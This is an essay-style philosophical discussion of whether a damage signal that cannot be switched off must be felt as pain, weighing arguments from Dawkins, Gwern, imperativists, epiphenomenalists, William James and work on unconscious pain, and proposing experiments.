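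Charles's decision to unplug the wire is therefore poor evidence that an alarm must be felt as pain in the threatened hand. A machine with no feelings would do the same if the alarm interfered with its goal and it could unplug the wire. The robot experiments don't resolve whether the alarm must be felt as pain either, because none of the robots could disconnect their alarms. A more informative experiment would give a robot control over its own damage signal and a reason to turn it off, then test whether some ranking of its goals would make it leave the signal on.

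## Whether an interrupt that cannot be switched off must be felt

Charles's alarm may have failed only because he could disconnect it, which nobody can do with a toothache. Some writers think a damage signal also has to hurt, because an animal clever enough to make its own plans would otherwise ignore it.

### Dawkins's red flag

The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), asked why pain has to be "so damned painful". An animal that picks up a red-hot cinder needs to drop it and leave other cinders alone. Dawkins imagines a little red flag going up painlessly in its brain that means "Don't do that again!" A painless change in the brain's wiring could have the same result.

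He has no decisive answer, but he suggests that pain helps because brains contain conflicting impulses. People can be torn between hunger and a wish to be slim, and torture victims may endure great pain before they betray their comrades. Dawkins imagines mutants who have the red flag instead of pain. They would make excellent spies, but in the wild they might ignore the flag too often and die sooner than their rivals. His argument can be set out in four steps:

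1. An animal with several goals can act against a warning of injury.
2. Animals that do this too often leave fewer descendants.
3. Animals would act against a painless warning more often than against a painful one.
4. So natural selection favours painful warnings.

The third step is the doubtful one, because Dawkins compares "intolerable" pain with a flag that is both weak and painless, and either could be the reason the mutants ignore it. Suppose a hungry animal sees food among hot embers. If the food counts for 5 in its decision and the flag for 2, the animal will reach in, as it would if a mild pain counted for 2. If the flag counts for 8, the animal will stay away, whether or not anything hurts.

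A clever animal might also learn to lower the flag, so the flag would have to be beyond its control. The argument therefore supports a heavily weighted signal that the animal can't switch off. Dawkins doesn't argue that only a feeling could have that much weight and stay out of the animal's control in a brain flexible enough to pursue many goals, but he would need this premise to show that the signal must be felt.

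He also thinks natural selection would favour red flags only if animals never overruled them, a standard that pain itself doesn't meet. A useful warning has to give way to some goals and not to others. Someone who could never overrule the pain of a hurt ankle, for example, couldn't run from a wolf.

Dawkins recognises that people who can't feel pain have no built-in substitute for it, so their cases don't test the red flag. Some set timers to remind themselves to change position during the day. A timer is a painless interrupt, but it works only if they remember to set it and choose to act on it.

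Dawkins (2011) later suggested that a clever species might need less pain because it can work out what is harmful, while a less intelligent one might need "a massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. This seems to conflict with his earlier suggestion, since a cleverer animal presumably has more goals that might lead it to ignore a warning. Both could be true if pain has two functions. Intelligence might make pain less necessary for learning that embers burn, but more necessary for staying away from them when there is something to gain.

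Dawkins argues more modestly that even if a painless red flag worked, natural selection would not replace pain with it just to spare animals suffering. This claim is harder to dispute. It could explain why animals that already feel pain have kept it, but not why damage signals came to be felt in the first place.

### A signal that the planner cannot rewrite

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more developed argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which begins with a business whose owner learns only whether it has gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a reliable test, but it comes too late and doesn't show which of millions of decisions was wrong. Companies therefore also use quicker measures, such as the number of daily users, which can mislead them.

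Gwern calls the slow, reliable test the outer loss and the quick, fallible measure the inner loss. The terms come from machine learning, where a loss is a score that a system is trained to keep low. For example, researchers trained programs to play capture the flag in teams. Each program learned from the points it scored during a match, which was fast but could teach a program to collect points and still lose the match. A second process therefore replaced programs that had poor match results.

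An animal's outer loss is its failure to survive and reproduce, and it can't learn much from its own death. In Gwern's view, pain gives it a reliable test while it is still alive. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal has to learn a great deal during its life, and its plans are often wrong.
2. If it could cancel its damage signals whenever a plan required it, a bad plan would also remove the evidence against itself.
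3. So the animal needs a damage signal that counts as a cost in its planning and that its planning can't cancel.
4. Only a painful signal can do this.
5. So the animal needs painful signals.

Gwern illustrates the second step with a creature that Morsella imagined in 2005. It feels pleasure whenever it does what it has judged best, so running across burning sand towards water feels good. Gwern asks what happens if the sand is hotter than the creature expected, or if there is no water.

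Suppose that the water is worth 10 units of damage to the creature, and that it expects a five-minute run across the sand to do 1 unit a minute. The sand actually does 4 units a minute. After one minute, a creature with a damage signal it can't rewrite expects 16 more units of damage if it goes on and only 4 if it turns back, so it turns back. A creature that relies on its original estimate expects only 4 more units if it goes on, so it keeps running and suffers 20 in all.

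The first three steps are persuasive, and they explain why it mattered that Charles could unplug his wire. Gwern also describes the Marsili family, whose mutation partly impairs their perception of pain. They feel pain only briefly and suffer broken bones and scars. Their case suggests that a damage signal has to last as well as hurt, though the mutation may weaken their pain in other ways too.

The fourth step has the same gap as Dawkins's argument. The creature turned back because its signal registered 4 and it couldn't change that number. Maass's simulated floor layer also had to stay below a cap that his program couldn't raise, but nothing in the program was designed to feel.

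It doesn't help to describe the signal as a punishment. Suppose that a learning program scores 0 for a safe step and −4 for a step that burns it. If a programmer adds 10 to every score, the program gets 10 for a safe step and 6 for a burn. Over a run of T steps, every plan's total rises by the same amount:

Σ(r_t + 10) = Σr_t + 10T

Here r_t is the score at step t. The program's best plan stays the same, although it no longer receives any negative scores. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), which Gwern quotes, concludes that a minus sign alone can't be the difference between suffering and happiness. The calculation assumes a fixed run length. If the program could end the run early, adding 10 might make continuing the better plan.

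Gwern also uses "painful" in two ways. At one point he identifies pain's felt quality with its force, writing that the "motivation itself is the qualia of pain". If "painful" means only that a signal motivates an animal and can't be dismissed by it, the fourth step is true by definition, and a heavily weighted red flag is already painful. But if it means that the signal hurts, the step needs support. Gwern argues that without painfulness, a burning hand would merely feel warm, and someone might enjoy the sensation. That is a good reason to give the signal some force, but it doesn't show that the force has to come from hurting.

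The essay extends the argument to mental fatigue, which Gwern thinks stops people from spending too long on one task and neglecting others. The cyclist Jure Robič could ride for thousands of kilometres despite elaborate hallucinations, and he was eventually killed while cycling. Gwern compares this fatigue to a timer, but a timer can work without feeling anything, as long as nobody can reset it too soon.

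Gwern also points out that people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by holding their breath or willing their hearts to stop. The heart doesn't need pain to protect it, because no decision can stop it directly. But people can hold their breath for a while, and the urge to breathe becomes very unpleasant. Perhaps feeling accompanies the demands that have to compete with a person's other goals. If so, feeling might be how the brain makes them compete, or it might accompany the competition without causing it.

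Gwern suggests that a superintelligent AI might not need painful pain if it could plan every movement flawlessly, allowing for all possible damage. But accurate predictions would not be enough, because a planner that gave no weight to the condition of its knees could foresee that a job would ruin them and still take it.

### Pain as a costly signal

A theory from biology might supply the premise that Dawkins and Gwern lack. Discover's *Why Does Pain Hurt?* describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues that pain is a burden that makes a signal reliable. The usual example of such a signal is a peacock's tail, which a peahen can trust as a sign of quality because a poor-quality male would struggle to maintain one. Similarly, if several processes in the brain compete to control what a person does after a bee sting, the burden of pain could make the damage signal more reliable than one that imposes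 no burden.

Edelman's proposal gives pain's badness a function, but it doesn't explain why the burden must be felt. A peacock's tail uses up food and exposes him to predators. A damage signal could similarly use up energy or interrupt useful work without hurting. It is also unclear why a signal within one body would need a safeguard against deception. A peacock can gain by deceiving a peahen, but in Martínez and Klein's signalling game, the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, so neither gains from deception. The proposal therefore needs evidence that parts of the brain have competing interests, and that only a felt burden would keep their signals reliable.

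### When the command is the feeling

Intentionalist imperativists would reject the choice between a signal that is felt and one that merely has a high priority. Their position is:

1. What a conscious state is like depends entirely on its content.
2. The content of a pain is a command to protect the body, with a ranking that makes it more or less intense.
3. So a conscious state with that content is a felt pain, and nothing further has to be added to make it hurt.

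On this view, the red flag might not be painless. Dawkins describes it as an "imperative admonition". If it were a command to protect a burnt paw, ranked above most other commands, and it played the right role in the animal's mind, it would be a pain. Klein and Martínez would also reject the idea of a pain with no force, since they think the point of such sensations is to motivate.

It is hard to say what the right role is without simply requiring the state to be conscious. If interrupting and outranking other signals were enough, the Autovon telephone network would have been in pain. If the state must also affect beliefs and desires, some future robot might meet the condition, and its designers could not make its damage signal painless just by not adding a feeling. Imperativists therefore still have to explain which kinds of priority amount to feeling, which is the original question in a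 different form.

### Whether pain demands attention because it hurts

Other philosophers think that pain has its force because of how it feels. This is how Fulkerson and Cohen explain why a patient must keep resisting a vaccine needle after deciding to sit still. The argument goes like this:

1. A pain can keep demanding attention after someone has weighed it and decided what to do.
2. The way the pain feels best explains this demand.
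3. So a signal without that feeling would not make the same demand.

Even if the second step is right, it doesn't follow that an interrupt that cannot be switched off must be felt. A loud noise may be keeping a person awake, but a bright light could have done so too. Similarly, feeling may give human pain its force, while a processor's interrupt line gets its force from the circuit.

The second step is also open to dispute. Burgess and Soland both explain a pain's intensity by attention, so on their accounts a pain doesn't first feel intense and then attract attention. *Painfulness is not a quale* denies that painfulness is a single felt quality and divides suffering into several parts, including a sensation, a desire for it to end and anguish that it might never end. Some of these could interrupt a person even if the sensation alone did not.

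People who hold the felt-quality view could instead argue that the feeling of pain gives a person a reason to act. The hurt of a burn seems to make it worthwhile to pull a hand away, whereas an interrupt stops a processor without making stopping worthwhile for it. This may be true, and it fits Bain's view that a pain both motivates and justifies. But it would show only that pain must be felt to matter to the person who has it. A damage signal could still protect a body without mattering to anyone.

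### Why pains go with harmful things

In an 1890 chapter reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, William James argued that feelings must have effects. He was opposing epiphenomenalism, then called the automaton theory, which is the view that events in the brain cause feelings but feelings have no effect on the brain or behaviour. Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which adds nothing to the engine's work.

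James noticed that burns, wounds, suffocation and hunger are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. There are exceptions, such as drunkenness, but he thought that they involved experiences that were not vital or not universal. His argument is:

1. Harmful events generally feel bad and beneficial ones generally feel good.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes.
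3. If feelings have no effects, natural selection can't explain it. Burns could be delightful and breathing could be agony, and animals would behave just as they do now.
4. So feelings probably affect behaviour.

James's second argument anticipates Dawkins and Gwern. A simple nervous system does a few things reliably, while a complex brain can respond to very slight differences but may go wrong. He compared the complex brain's performance to throws of dice, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour of the animal's interests. As evidence, he noted that people are barely conscious of habitual actions but "agonizingly" conscious before a dangerous leap. This would be a reason for flexible animals to have feelings, though an unfelt bias in the brain could have the same effect.

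Epiphenomenalists answer that one brain event can cause both the feeling and the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) compares the feeling to a barometer, which falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. When someone touches a hot stove, the hand pulls away before the pain begins, so the pain can't have caused that movement. Epiphenomenalists suggest that the causal order may be the same in less extreme cases, where people don't notice it.

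Epiphenomenalists also have a reply to James's point that harmful things tend to be unpleasant. Some brain events register a stimulus, such as heat on the skin. Others belong to a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Natural selection can match these two kinds of event because both affect behaviour. Epiphenomenalists define pleasure as whatever feeling results from the events that encourage repetition, and displeasure as whatever feeling results from the events that encourage avoidance. On these definitions, harmful stimuli will generally cause displeasure, even if displeasure has no effects.

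This reply explains why the feeling that goes with burns deserves the name "displeasure", but it may not explain why that feeling is nasty. James could accept the definition and still ask why the events that make an animal avoid burns don't produce the feeling we now get from a warm bath.

But Robinson, in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, reports a difficulty for James's side too. Suppose feelings do affect the brain, but pain leads to avoidance only because of a contingent law of nature. In a world with the opposite law, agony would make animals approach things and delight would make them flee. Natural selection there would favour animals that felt agony when eating and delight when burnt, and they would survive as well as we do. So natural selection can't explain why we live under our law instead of that one.

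James could avoid this difficulty by claiming that agony drives creatures away by its very nature, so the opposite law is impossible. That is close to the felt-quality view. A physicalist who thinks that a pain is a brain event could make the same claim, and would also agree with James that pains have effects. James's argument is good evidence that feeling has effects in animals like us, but neither the argument nor these two positions show that a different kind of damage signal couldn't have the same effects.

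The dispute also matters for the evidence, because researchers rely on people's reports of pain. If pain has no effects, it doesn't cause anyone to say "I am in terrible pain", and critics conclude such reports would be worthless. Epiphenomenalists reply that a report can still be reliable if the person would not have made it without being in pain, just as a falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm.

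### Whether there are pains that nobody feels

If pains could exist unfelt, a pain might interrupt someone without any experience. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that a pain nobody feels does not exist. Saul Kripke, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on pain, later made a similar point.

Everyday speech is less consistent, since people also describe a pain as something in a thigh or a tooth. If a pain in the thigh were just a physical condition of the thigh, a person would still be in pain after an anaesthetic had completely numbed it, which philosophers have usually thought absurd. According to *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power*, Sytsma and Reuter have challenged this view with experiments that purport to show that ordinary people do think of pain as a bodily condition. The paper itself investigates whether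 individuals differ in how they think about pain. If Sytsma and Reuter are right, a soldier with a painless wound might have an unfelt pain in the ordinary sense. But this would only show how people use the word "pain", not whether the soldier's damage signal could protect him without being felt.

Some philosophers defend a different kind of unconscious pain. Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, discusses Dan Haybron's example of a refrigerator that whines so constantly that its owner stops noticing. When the compressor stops, he suddenly enjoys the silence and realises how obnoxious the noise had been. Ben Bramble takes cases like this to show that people can have unpleasant experiences without being aware of them:

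1. The owner feels relief when the noise stops.
2. Relief of this kind normally follows something unpleasant.
3. He wasn't aware of the noise while it lasted.
4. So he was having an unpleasant experience of which he was unaware.

Chris Heathwood accepts that the experience was unpleasant but thinks the owner was aware of the noise in a weak sense, because he would notice if it stopped. Bramble replies that the owner notices his relief, which is not the same as noticing that a sound has ended. Fred Feldman thinks the owner had no unpleasant experience until the change in the sound caught his attention. In this view, the owner briefly hears the noise fading, dislikes it and is then glad it has gone. Fanciullo objects that Haybron's story has no such moment, and that Feldman has to explain the relief without it.

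Fanciullo answers that the owner was only disposed to find the noise unpleasant. The same could be true of the woman with the sprained ankle while she talks to her friend on the telephone. Her ankle would hurt if her attention returned to it, but until then she is not in pain. This view agrees with Reid and explains why we are tempted to say that the pain was there all along.

Even if Bramble is right, his cases aren't examples of a painless red flag. He thinks the noise made the owner's experience worse, so the owner felt something unpleasant without noticing it. Dawkins's red flag would be a signal that isn't part of the animal's experience at all.

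### Findings that would favour each side

An experiment could test whether damage signals can compete with other goals without being felt. Volunteers might choose repeatedly between two plates to rest a hand on. One would be warm enough to activate the nerves that signal damage, but mild enough that volunteers felt no pain on many trials. If they drifted away from that plate on those trials, and drifted less when it paid more money, that would be strong evidence that a signal needs only priority, not feeling, to compete with other goals. If equally strong signals affected these choices only when people felt them, feeling would look much more important.

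As in the experiments on attention, volunteers might have felt something too faint to report. Asking them to bet on which plate was warmer could help test this, since people who noticed a difference should win more often than chance. But volunteers might also win by guessing from a signal they didn't feel, so a failure to beat chance would be easier to interpret than a success.

Intentionalist imperativists need the command and the feeling to vary together. The most damaging finding for pure imperativism would be two pains that felt different but led a person to the same protective actions and the same trade-offs against every other demand. The dental patients who took fentanyl come close, because their pain felt weaker but just as unpleasant. Nobody tested whether they would have made the same trade-offs to get rid of it. If weaker pains always carried less weight in such choices, Klein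 and Martínez's account of intensity would be more credible.

Epiphenomenalism is harder to test because it predicts the same behaviour as the view that feelings have effects. Timing could provide some evidence. If the brain settled on a flexible response, such as hopping on one foot to rest the other, before the person felt any pain, the pain came too late to cause that choice, though it might still affect how long she kept hopping. If the pain came first, epiphenomenalists could say that an earlier brain event caused both the pain and the choice.

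If a robot kept its own damage signal switched on and weighed damage sensibly against several different kinds of goals, it would be evidence against the premise that Dawkins and Gwern need, but only for people who were sure that the robot felt nothing. An imperativist might conclude instead that the engineers had built a robot that could be in pain.
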